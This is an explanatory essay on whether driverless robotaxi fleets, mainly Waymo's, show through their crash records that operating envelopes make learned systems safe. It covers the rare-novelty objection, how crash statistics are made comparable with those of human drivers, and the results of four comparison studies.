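# Whether the safety records of driverless fleets show that operating envelopes work for learned systems

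## What an operating envelope is, and what crash records are asked to prove

A robotaxi is a taxi that software drives for the whole trip, with no human driver. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project, runs the largest robotaxi service in the United States. Like its competitors, Waymo limits its cars to places, roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that it declares in advance. Engineers call this set of conditions the operational design domain (ODD). A plainer name is the operating envelope.

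Operating envelopes have begun to interest people who don't work on cars. Robotaxis are learned systems: much of their behaviour comes from training on data, and nobody can check it by reading a list of rules. If an envelope can make such a system safe enough for public streets, it might do the same for other kinds of AI. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) proposes using envelopes in this way, and treats their "success" in autonomous driving as settled. The main public evidence for that success is the crash record of one company.

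Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody in the driver's seat by the end of June 2026, up from 74,000 in September 2020. About nine tenths of those miles were in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles. The fleet had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 (DiMauro 2026, *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet*), and the company wants 20,000 by the end of 2027. It was serving 13 areas in November (Aguilar Prieto 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). In January the company reported more than 450,000 paid trips a week across four states. By September California alone accounted for about 357,000 a week, according to state data (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*).

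Hubbard also found that nearly half of Waymo's miles in the state carried no passenger. Waymo calls all of these miles "rider-only", but "driverless" is more accurate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) prefer "driverless" for the same reason in *Rise of the machines*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety. They add that other operators publish little or no mileage and that no national rule requires them to. Crash rates can't be calculated without mileage, so most of what anyone can say about the safety record of driverless fleets is about Waymo.

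### Waymo's envelope in California

In California the manufacturer writes the envelope and the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) approves it. Draft rules from the California DMV (2025) also require the manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside the envelope.

Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026) allows its cars to use freeways, highways, city streets, rural roads, parking lots and driveways, at any speed limit, at any hour, and in all rain and fog. The only condition it excludes is widespread snow or ice on the roadway. The approved territory reaches into 18 counties, which hold most of California's population (Electrek, 2026). In August 2026, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) gave Waymo the last approval it needed to carry passengers throughout that territory.

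This envelope is very wide, but it used to be narrower. Waymo's first deployment permit, from 2021, covered parts of San Francisco and San Mateo counties, on roads with limits up to 65 mph, in rain and light fog, according to the California DMV. Nuro's envelope is still narrow. The California DMV lists it as 25 to 35 mph in two counties, in fair weather, including light rain and moderate fog. Small exclusions can also differ between editions of the same document. Waymo's guide for emergency crews (Waymo, 2024) lists snow and ice as the only limiting weather or road condition, while another edition, with a 65 mph cap, also excludes flooded roads and mountain roads.

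The legal envelope on file changes every year or so, and within it Waymo also sets a narrower working envelope that it can change at will. Waymo runs without a driver only inside mapped boundaries where it has tested the cars. That service area covered about 1,400 square miles in 11 cities in May 2026, and *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026) describes a further expansion in October. Within those boundaries, Waymo can tighten the limits for some or all of its cars by time of day, by weather or around particular road features. The public statement does not list these adjustments. For example, the cars used freeways in only five of the 13 areas, and in none after California's ban in November 2026.

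A car that meets conditions outside the limits in force is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition". California's regulations define this as a "low-risk operating condition" that the vehicle resorts to when the automated system fails, or when a human driver does not respond to a request to take over. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) describes it as basically where the vehicle stops, and what it does while stopped, when a trip cannot or should not continue. According to Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), the company's software chooses the spot by weighing open kerb space, other road users, parking law, the type of road and the effect on traffic, much as it does for an ordinary drop-off. Staff can also advise the car remotely.

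Stopping can be risky for everyone else. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, describe robotaxis in San Francisco that froze to avoid a possible crash and got in the way of emergency crews. They also point out that while a pilot is supposed to keep an aircraft out of weather it cannot handle, a driverless car has to keep itself within its envelope. It also needs an acceptable response when something suddenly forces it outside.

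### Level 4, and what "learned" means

SAE International, an engineering standards body, grades driving automation in numbered levels. At Level 4, the system does the whole driving task within its envelope and handles its own failures there, without expecting a person to take over. The envelope is therefore part of the definition of Level 4. Only a Level 5 system, which nobody operates, would have no such limits. Waymo accordingly makes each readiness decision for a particular envelope, use and vehicle, as Webb, Smith and colleagues describe in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020).

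To build a learned component, engineers collect examples, such as camera images in which people have marked the pedestrians. A training procedure then adjusts the numerical parameters of a neural network until its outputs fit the examples. In conventional software, a programmer writes the rule and another can review it, but no line of code in a trained network defines a pedestrian. A practical robotaxi combines learned and hand-written parts, and the learned parts handle much of the seeing and predicting. Testers can observe how those parts behave in the cases they try, but they can't determine by inspection how the parts will behave in other cases.

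Training data are also scarcest for the dangerous events that matter most to safety. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, argue that this scarcity is the root of the safety problem. In their account, dangerous events are rare, and driving situations vary in so many ways at once that even a huge collection of ordinary driving contains few examples of any given danger. They also described autonomous vehicles as significantly less safe than human drivers. Waymo's record has since made that judgement outdated, but their argument about rarity does not depend on it.

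### The rare-novelty objection

An operating envelope lists the conditions in which a system may operate, but it doesn't determine what particular people, vehicles and objects will be doing at a given moment. The rare-novelty objection, as it can be called, is that the system can still meet unforeseen situations within its envelope, and a good average record is weak evidence of how it will handle them.

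Suppose a robotaxi is driving along a dry residential street in Sacramento at two in the afternoon, where the limit is 25 mph. A gas main is leaking under the road ahead. The first utility worker to arrive has no cones, so he has parked his pickup half across the lane and is waving people back with a clipboard. Some residents stand talking on the pavement. There is no smoke and no siren. The place, road, speed, weather and hour are all inside the operating envelope. Everything the car can see is familiar too, because it has met badly parked pickups, men with clipboards and chatting neighbours thousands of times. The usual response to a badly parked pickup is to drive round it, but here that would take the car and its passenger over the leak.

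The case is hard because everything in the scene is ordinary. The survey *Edge Case Detection in Automated Driving* (2024) distinguishes an edge case, where one parameter lies at its limit, from a corner case, where normal parameters combine into something rare. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has pressed the objection for years, similarly argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that the combination may be the only thing that is new. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) lists two separate things a car must determine at all times, whether it is inside its envelope and whether it is in a scenario like those its makers tested. The car on the Sacramento street passes the first check, but for the second it would have to recognize what a clipboard means.

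A manufacturer can draw a tighter envelope, but it can exclude only the conditions it can name. A draft United Nations regulation, as the law firm Sidley summarises it, requires manufacturers to describe other road users and traffic context as well as roads and weather. However, *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2023) concludes that the envelope of a real road is too complex and open for anyone to anticipate every rare case.

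Koopman (2018), in slides for a NASA workshop, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical car that meets an unsafe surprise once every million miles. If there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once in 100 million miles, engineers will meet each kind about ten times in a billion miles of testing, and with luck they will fix them all. If there are instead 100,000 kinds, each occurring once in 100 billion miles, the same testing still produces about a thousand surprises, but nearly all of them are different, and they cover only 1% of the kinds. Fixing every one of them raises the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

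The two fleets have completely different prospects, but they can't be told apart by their averages, which are the same before any repairs. In a blog post, *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman warned that any simple method of driving until something fails and then fixing it could prove ineffective against a distribution of the second sort.

The calculation assumes that each repair fixes exactly one kind of surprise. Whether this is true of learned systems is one of the main points in dispute. Training on one improvised roadblock may or may not help a car handle the next ten. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* also acknowledges that rare situations are not necessarily difficult, so a car may cope perfectly well with something it has never encountered.

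The arithmetic also weakens the objection in one respect. A fleet with 100,000 kinds of surprise still meets one every million miles, so it would have met about 271 over 271.3 million miles. Any crashes they caused are already in the count. A low crash rate is therefore evidence that unforeseen situations, taken together, have not caused many injuries so far. The objection still holds for harms too rare or too severe to have shown up yet, including a fault that affects many cars on the same day because they all run the same software. It also holds wherever the mix of situations changes, such as when the fleet moves to a new city.

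Waymo has long handled unfamiliar situations by having the car stop. In 2018 Smart Cities Dive quoted the company as saying that a car facing a situation it is unprepared for "comes to a safe stop until it does understand how to proceed". This works in many situations that nobody foresaw, but only if the software detects that something is wrong. The car in Sacramento may not detect a problem, and if it does stop, it may stop on top of the leak.

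### Three claims that people run together

The claim that Waymo's record shows that the envelope works can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may give very little support to another.

The harm claim is that the fleet causes less harm per mile than human drivers would. Testing this requires crash and mileage counts for both the fleet and human drivers on comparable roads, plus a correction for crashes that people never report. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its human benchmark, and Teoh and colleagues, using a different method, also found a large reduction. The choice of human benchmark matters too. Waymo compares its cars with the average driver, whereas the UN regulation requires driverless cars to match or exceed a competent one, according to UN News (2026). Harms that involve no collision, such as blocking a fire engine, must be counted separately.

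The claim for operating envelopes is that the restrictions are the reason for the good record. Crash totals cannot establish this, because the same cars also have expensive sensors, a cautious driving style and human staff on call. It would help to compare similar software under wider and narrower limits, or different companies' software under similar limits. Waymo's own history offers a rough test, since its California envelope has grown from parts of two counties to 18 counties, on roads with any speed limit. If the narrow limits were the reason for the good record, the crash rate should have worsened as they were relaxed, unless the software improved quickly enough to hide the effect. Anyone who wants to apply operating envelopes to another kind of AI needs this claim to be true, though a passenger deciding whether to get in does not.

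The novelty claim is a prediction that the fleet will handle severe situations it has not yet met. A fleet could satisfy the harm claim for years and still fail this one. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, therefore treats a lower rate of harm as only the starting point for safety. Better evidence would include how often new kinds of failure still appear as the miles add up, and how often cars detect situations they cannot handle. It would also include how the cars perform in their first months in an unfamiliar city and in staged situations that the developers kept out of training. Waymo describes its crash figures as "retrospective validation" and says that it instead judges readiness through its safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.

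## How to build a fair comparison between robotaxis and human drivers

The harm claim is the easiest of the three to test, but companies report robotaxi crashes under different rules from those police use to record human drivers' crashes. Nearly every choice about how to reconcile the two sets of records changes the result. Some mistakes make robotaxis look safer than they are, but more of them make human drivers look safer than they are.

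### Counting the fleet's crashes

In the United States, the fleet's crash count comes from reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, first issued the order in 2021 to help it find defects in automated vehicles. The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), applies to crashes on public roads in which the automated system was engaged during the crash or at any time in the 30 seconds before it. A company has five days to report a crash if anyone dies or goes to hospital for treatment, an airbag deploys, a vehicle needs towing, or a vehicle strikes a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Companies list lesser crashes in a monthly report.

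Until June 2025, companies had to report crashes that caused any damage. They may now leave out a less serious crash if they expect the damage to be $1,000 or less, unless the robotaxi was the only vehicle involved or struck something itself. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice defending the new rules, the aim was to filter out crashes in which another vehicle hits a stationary robotaxi. That is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it makes the data on minor crashes unusable for comparison with human drivers, because no human data set leaves out crashes according to who hit whom. Waymo (2025) therefore stopped publishing its comparison for crashes with any damage.

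Waymo expects no effect on its injury figures because, it says, companies must still report every injury crash. The order's wording is slightly looser. If a driver bumps a robotaxi from behind, causing $600 of damage, and a passenger complains of a sore neck but doesn't go to hospital, the order doesn't seem to require a report unless a vehicle is towed or an airbag deploys. Omitting such crashes would make the fleet's injury rate look better than it is. There are probably few of them, and Waymo may well report them anyway. But these cars are often hit while stationary. The automated vehicle was standing still in 429 of the 736 crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied.

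The next step is to remove duplicate reports. Several companies may have reported the same crash, and NHTSA warns that the totals in some of its charts can exceed the number of crashes. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records from July 2021 to the end of 2024 and found 977 separate incidents, so counting every record as an incident would have overstated the total by 73%.

A fair comparison also has to exclude some genuine incidents, because police data don't count similar ones against human drivers. Police list a vehicle in a crash only if something touched it, whereas NHTSA also asks for reports of crashes that a robotaxi contributed to without contact, say by braking so sharply that two other cars collide. Waymo leaves these out of its comparison. It also leaves out robotaxis hit while waiting in a legal parking space, since police treat a parked car as a fixed object. Teoh and colleagues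 drop crashes in car parks, garages and driveways for a similar reason. Without the no-contact crashes, though, the comparison can't show whether robotaxis provoke collisions between other cars more often than human drivers do.

Companies record the operator type of a driverless car differently, which makes it easy to miscount when separating driverless crashes from those of test cars with someone behind the wheel. Waymo enters "None", while Cruise, a General Motors company that ended its driverless service in 2023, entered a remote operator. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that selecting only "None" for 2021 to 2024 yields 455 Waymo crashes and one from another company. A researcher could easily mistake that result for a picture of the whole industry.

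The report form also asks whether the vehicle was inside its operating envelope at the time, which would be very useful to know. But a company can ask NHTSA to keep its answer confidential, and in 2026 the agency declined to require more detail about it.

### Finding the miles

Companies still choose whether to publish their mileage. In its 2026 notice, NHTSA decided against collecting mileage from every company. It described the order as an early-warning system for defects and said it had not designed the order for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can still demand mileage in a particular investigation. It also plans to make the order a permanent regulation, which may give the public another chance to argue for mileage reporting.

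A fleet's crash count and mileage must cover the same driving. If a company counted miles driven with a safety driver on board but left out the crashes from those miles, its crash rate would be too low. Including freeway miles could also make a fleet look safer than it is, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets. Waymo has driven relatively little on freeways, so its comparison is for surface streets.

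### Choosing outcomes that both records share

Companies report many contacts so slight that no ordinary driver would call the police. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or objects, the impact changed the vehicles' velocity by less than 1 mph. Teoh and colleagues judged 78% of the 736 crashes they studied too minor for a reasonable person to report. Comparing all of these with police-reported human crashes would make the fleet look much worse than it is.

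Estimates of unreported crashes are too rough to use for scaling up the human figures. Waymo's page gives two federal figures for the share of crashes causing only property damage that are never reported to police, 60% and 69.7%. The first would multiply the police count by 2.5 and the second by 3.3. Police-recorded crashes are also hard to compare between states, because California's records omit many that caused only property damage.

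Waymo therefore focuses on more serious outcomes. It counts them for everyone in the crash, inside or outside the robotaxi, regardless of fault.

| Outcome | How Waymo counts the fleet's crashes | How it counts human crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | The company's report alleges an injury of any severity | Police record at least one injury; Waymo then adds an allowance for unreported crashes |
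| Airbag deployment | An airbag deploys in any vehicle involved | The same, from police reports, with no allowance |
| Serious injury or worse | The police report records an incapacitating injury or a death | The same, with no allowance |

To count serious injuries, Waymo requests the police report on each crash it has reported as serious or fatal, because police also judged severity in the human data. If the report hasn't arrived before publication, Waymo marks the case "unknown". Waymo could also miss a crash that it described as moderate but police later coded as incapacitating. Both gaps make the fleet look safer than it is. Deaths belong in the same category as serious injuries, because otherwise a system that turned serious injuries into deaths would appear to improve.

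Towing is a poor measure of crash severity for robotaxis. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle needed a tow, compared with 159 in which the other party's vehicle did. Fleet operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even when the damage is light, so counting tows makes the fleet's crashes look more severe than they are.

Empty cars bias the comparison in favour of robotaxis. A human-driven car always has at least one person in it, while about half of the driverless Waymo cars in the more serious crashes that Teoh and colleagues analysed had nobody inside. In Jang's estimates, 28% of driverless crashes above a severity threshold involved an injury, compared with 66% of comparable human crashes. For driverless cars with passengers the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Having fewer people at risk benefits the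 public, but it isn't evidence of how well the software drives. Airbag deployment is a useful check because, according to Waymo, its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

### Building the human benchmark

Waymo takes human drivers' crashes from state databases of police reports and their mileage from state traffic estimates. It restricts both to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates and to the kinds of road its cars use, leaving out freeways. The benchmark for injury crashes depends heavily on location, at 6.71 crashed vehicles per million miles in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles. Because robotaxis work mostly in dense cities, comparing them with a national average would tend to make them look worse than they are.

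The police never hear about many human crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, so the corrected figure is the police count divided by 0.68, an increase of 47%, not 32%. The estimate combines several sources, has no confidence interval and may not suit every city. Even without this correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, rather than 82%. Waymo doesn't apply the correction to airbag deployments or serious injuries. People probably under-report some of those too, so this choice slightly understates the fleet's advantage.

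A fair comparison also adjusts for where in a city the cars drive. Suppose human drivers have 6 crashed vehicles per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs, and do a quarter of their driving downtown, for an average of 3. A robotaxi fleet that does three quarters of its driving downtown should be compared with a benchmark of 5. If the fleet's rate were 3, it would look no better than human drivers without the adjustment, but its rate would be 40% below the correct benchmark.

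Waymo makes this correction by dividing each area into cells of about half a square mile and weighting the human crash rate in each cell by the fleet's miles there. On data to July 2024, this raised the benchmark by 18% for airbag deployments and 29% for injuries. The adjustment is sensible, but it moves the result in the company's favour. If the 29% still holds, removing both this adjustment and the correction for unreported crashes would shrink Waymo's advantage but still leave a reduction in injury crashes of about two thirds.

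Differences in time of day are harder to remove, because the traffic data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, and 41% of the Waymo crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human crashes. If that reflects more night driving, the human benchmark is too low for the fleet. The benchmark can also be out of date. Waymo's releases up to September 2025 appear from their file names to have used human data from 2022. Teoh and colleagues found that between 2022 and 2024 the human crash rate rose from 4.21 to 5.55 per million miles in Phoenix and fell from 2.55 to 2.03 in San Francisco, so an old benchmark can be too low or too high.

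The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but calculating their crash rate would require knowing how many miles they drive, which no public source records. In its collision avoidance tests, Waymo does compare its system with an unimpaired driver whose eyes are on the conflict.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

Another mistake is to compare the crash rate of human drivers with the crashed-vehicle rate of a fleet. This is easy to do because official summaries usually list crashes, while a fleet's record counts vehicles. In Waymo's example, two human drivers each cover 100 miles and then collide with each other. That is one crash in 200 miles, or 0.5 crashes per 100 miles. But two vehicles crashed, so the crashed-vehicle rate is 1 per 100 miles.

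Suppose a robotaxi drives 100 miles and collides with a car from outside the fleet. The company records 1 crashed vehicle per 100 miles, the same rate as for each of the human drivers. Compared with the figure of 0.5, though, the robotaxi would seem to crash twice as often, because the fleet's total leaves out the other car's miles.

The real figures show nearly the same gap. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. Comparing a fleet's crashed vehicles per million miles with the crash rate of 1.9 would overstate the fleet's relative crash rate by nearly 80%.

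Counting injured people per mile would create a different bias. As a fleet grows, more of its crashes involve two of its own cars, so the same number of injured people is spread over more fleet miles. The rate would fall even if each car crashed as often as before. This method also can't be used with the federal reports, because they give only the worst injury in each crash.

### The ratio and its interval

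The last step is to divide the fleet's crash rate by the human rate and estimate how much chance could have affected the result. Serious injuries are a good example because the numbers are small. Through June 2026, Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, or 55 fewer. The only whole number of crashes that fits both figures is 3, where human drivers would have had about 58. The percentages for individual cities imply the same total, with two crashes in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. Waymo's downloadable files identify the individual crashes.

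The ratio is 3 divided by 58, or about 0.05. But a fleet with the same underlying risk might, by luck, have had one such crash or six. The usual way to allow for this is the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events that occur at a steady average rate. For a count of 3, the exact 95% interval for the true average runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. If the true average were 8.8, a count of 3 or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. If it were 0.6, a count of 3 or more would be equally unlikely. Dividing the interval by 58 gives 1% to 15% of the human figure, a reduction of 85% to 99%.

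Waymo's own method also accounts for random variation in the human crash count, but this makes hardly any difference because the human data cover billions of miles. In a demonstration with 34 airbag crashes over 71.1 million fleet miles, the uncertainty interval barely changed once the human data covered more than 100 million miles.

The number of unknown cases matters more. If police reports showed that two more crashes were serious, the count would rise to 5 and the reduction would be 91%, with an interval from about 80% to 97%. The interval also doesn't account for errors in the benchmark. If the benchmark were twice as high as it should be, people would really have had 29 such crashes. With the original count of 3, the reduction would still be 90% and the interval would start at about 70%, so only a very large error would eliminate the advantage.

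Single cities support much weaker conclusions. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, because it has had none in either. Human drivers would have had about 10 in Los Angeles, and a count of zero is compatible with an average of up to 3.7, so the reduction there is at least about 63%. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had only 1.9, which is about half of 3.7, so we can't yet rule out that the fleet there is more dangerous than human drivers.

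The calculation also assumes that crashes are independent. A software fault that caused several crashes on the same day would break this assumption, and the interval would then be too narrow.

### The RAVE checklist and other methods

Many of these rules appear in the RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist, a set of recommendations for studies of this kind. Researchers at Waymo and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety helped write it, and work is under way to turn it into an international standard. A key recommendation is to reconcile differences in crash reporting before comparing anything. The checklist also recommends giving crashes per mile rather than miles per crash. Going from 250,000 to 500,000 miles per crash halves the crash rate, while going from 750,000 to 1 million cuts it by only a quarter, even though both add 250,000 miles per crash.

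*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), the peer-reviewed study behind much of Waymo's current method, followed the checklist, and the company's researchers published their own assessment of how well it complied. Following a checklist forces researchers to disclose choices that would otherwise be easy to hide, though it can't make the data better. Outside scrutiny also helps. In an October 2024 release, Waymo began to count injuries of unknown severity, which added four crashes it had previously left out. It thanked two outside readers for prompting some of the changes in that release.

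Researchers can also avoid police data altogether by using insurance claims. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims against Waymo's fleet with claims against human drivers from the same postcodes. People have a financial reason to make a claim whether or not the police came, and insurers can use their records to separate out newer cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. However, few outsiders can get the data. Liability claims also cover only harm for which somebody holds the insured driver responsible, so they leave out some crashes that a full count would include.

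Teoh and colleagues also used police data, but instead of adding unreported crashes to the human total, they removed from the fleet's total the crashes that an ordinary person would not have reported. Three researchers read the written account of each crash and coded whether an ordinary person would have reported it, ignoring damage to the car's expensive sensors and settling disagreements by discussion. They counted every "maybe" as a "yes", which makes the fleet's record look worse. As a rough check on the coding, they could use the federal records, which mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes coded "yes", 42% of those coded "maybe" and 16% of those coded "no". This method requires no assumption about how many crashes people fail to report, but it relies on judgement. It is also slow, and they call it unsustainable as fleets grow.

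Jang used a language model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, to read operators' descriptions of crashes, and examined which types of crash were likely once a crash had happened. This method doesn't need mileage, so it can include companies that don't publish theirs, but it can't show whether any of them crash more or less often than people. Another weakness is that the operators write the descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had struck the other party, but the model identified only seven of these from the descriptions.

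## What the comparisons of Waymo with human drivers found

Four studies have compared Waymo's driverless cars with human drivers, each over at least 25 million miles. The studies use different records of human crashes, and their results for individual cities differ, but in all four the driverless cars had a much better safety record than human drivers.

### The four studies

Waymo publishes the largest comparison and updates it as new federal crash reports come out. Over the 271.3 million miles to June 2026, the fleet had about 183 crashes with an injury, compared with about 1,024 expected from Waymo's human benchmark. That is 82% fewer, with a 95% interval of roughly 79% to 85% by the Poisson method. The fleet also had about 80 crashes in which an airbag deployed in any vehicle, compared with 437 expected for human drivers, which is also 82% fewer, with an interval of 77% to 85%. The 95%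 reduction in serious injuries is based on only three crashes, so its interval is wider, from 85% to 99%.

The reduction in airbag crashes has changed little as the fleet has grown. By the end of 2024, Waymo had driven 44 million miles in Phoenix and San Francisco with 13 airbag crashes, 83% fewer than the expected 78, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*.

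*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the fleet had 96% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark (87% to 99%). The study is useful because outside peer reviewers examined its method, but it isn't separate evidence about the cars, since Waymo's own researchers wrote it and its miles are an early part of the 271.3 million.

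Swiss Re's study with Waymo covers insurance claims over 25.3 million miles in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. Waymo's *New Swiss Re study* (2024) reports nine property damage claims and two bodily injury claims, where human drivers would have had 78 and 26, reductions of 88% and 92%. Because there were only two injury claims, the confidence interval for the 92% figure is wide, from about 72% to 99%.

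Of the four comparisons, only the one by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety was done without Waymo's participation. Teoh and colleagues covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 and found 64 crashes that a reasonable person would or might have reported to the police. The fleet's rate was 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% lower than the human rate of 4.06 (rate ratio 0.32, interval 0.25 to 0.40). Fourteen of the 64 crashes involved a known injury, which makes the injury crash rate 81% lower than the human one (interval 68% to 89%). In another seven crashes, the severity of any injuries was unclear from the reports. If all seven were injury crashes and none of the similar human cases were, the reduction would still be about 72%.

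The Institute's study is not fully independent, because it relies on Waymo's mileage figures and written accounts of its crashes. But Waymo would need to have overstated its mileage more than fivefold for that error alone to explain the 82% reduction.

### Why such different benchmarks give nearly the same answer

The two main sources found similar reductions in injury crashes, 82% and 81%, but the rates behind them are very different. This table shows vehicles in injury crashes per million miles. The company's data run to June 2026, and the Institute's cover 2021 to 2024.

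| Area | Company data: fleet | Company data: humans | Reduction | Institute data: fleet | Institute data: humans | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 | 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 | 1.27 | 75% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 | 1.73 | 78% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 0 | 1.42 | too few miles |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | not covered | not covered | not covered |
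| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% |

Waymo's human benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71, which is 5.3 times the Institute's. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes, without which the benchmark would be 4.56. Waymo's weighting by district explains another part. If the weighting raised the San Francisco figure by 29%, as it did across the cities in earlier data, removing it as well would lower the benchmark to about 3.5.

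That is still 2.8 times the Institute's figure, and most of the remaining gap probably comes from the different areas the two benchmarks cover. Waymo uses crashes and mileage from the counties where it operates. Teoh and colleagues use the whole urbanized area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, even though Waymo's cars stayed roughly within San Francisco during the study period. The Institute's benchmark is therefore probably too low for the dense streets where the fleet drove.

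The official mileage figures are also questionable. Estimated human mileage in the San Francisco area rose by 28% in 2024, while the number of crashes fell by 4%. In Phoenix, estimated mileage fell by 18% while the number of crashes barely changed, so the apparent rise in the human crash rate there may be mostly an artefact. Teoh and colleagues suspect a data error or a change in state reporting, but they found in sensitivity checks that the anomalies made no real difference to their conclusions.

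The two sources also count the fleet's injuries differently. Waymo includes every alleged injury, whereas the Institute's researchers left out cases in which, for example, a person complained of pain but then left the scene. Their full sample, which includes other companies, had 75 crashes with a recorded injury, and they judged 34 of these too minor to report. This difference is the main reason the fleet's rate is so much lower in their data.

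Across all the cities, the Institute's human benchmark is lower than Waymo's by a factor of 2.5, and its rate for the fleet is lower by a factor of 2.4, so the ratio between fleet and humans hardly changes. This is partly the result of sound method, because each source tries to apply the same reporting standard to both sides. It is also partly luck, because the Institute finds a smaller reduction than Waymo in San Francisco and larger ones in Phoenix and Los Angeles, and these differences cancel out.

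The Institute's totals pool all human driving in the four areas, so Los Angeles makes up 41% of the human miles but only 10% of Waymo's. Weighting each city's human rate by Waymo's mileage there lowers the overall reduction from 68% to 67%, and the reduction in injury crashes from 81% to 79%.

San Francisco also has the weakest result for crashes of all severities. Waymo's rate there was only 35% below the human rate, with an interval from about 4% to 58%. Streetsblog (2026) suggested that inconsistent reporting of crashes to police might explain this. More than half of the human crashes in the San Francisco data involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that many minor human crashes are missing. Among crashes with no recorded injury, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was about 10% higher than the human rate. Under-recording is the likelier explanation, since it would be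 odd for the fleet to be so much better at avoiding injuries there but no better at avoiding minor crashes. Still, nobody has shown that Waymo has fewer minor crashes in San Francisco than human drivers do.

The Austin figure, 3% above the human rate, is very uncertain because it comes from only two crashes in about 555,000 miles. The interval runs from 87% below the human rate to nearly four times that rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its own data show 84% fewer injury crashes.

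The San Francisco benchmark is contentious, and it accounts for more than half of the injury crashes that Waymo expects of human drivers across all its cities. Leaving the city out would lower Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes from 82% to 73%. A harsher test is to compare all of Waymo's alleged injuries, 0.67 per million miles, with the Institute's uncorrected police figure of 1.49. This still gives a 55% reduction, even though it is unfair to Waymo because it includes the fleet's minor injuries and leaves out the human ones that went unreported.

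### Which crashes the fleet avoids

The reductions vary greatly by type of crash. These are the company's figures for crashes with an injury, to June 2026.

| Type of crash | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |
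| Between vehicles side by side | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Secondary crash, following an earlier collision | 55 | 23 | 59% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |

Intersections account for nearly half of the 841 injury crashes that the fleet is estimated to have avoided. Front-to-rear crashes make up about a sixth of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but almost half of Waymo's. The pattern is similar for crashes in which an airbag deployed, with 95% fewer than expected at intersections and 41% fewer front-to-rear. Waymo had nine head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, compared with an expected 13, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

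In the two-vehicle front-to-rear crashes that Teoh and colleagues studied, driverless Waymos struck the car in front twice and were struck from behind 13 times. When human drivers collide with each other this way, they are the striking and the struck driver equally often as a group, because each crash has one of each. Waymo's rate of hitting the car in front was 91% below the human rate, with an interval of 63% to 98%. Its rate of being hit from behind was 40% lower, but the interval runs from 65% lower to 3% higher, so there may be no difference.

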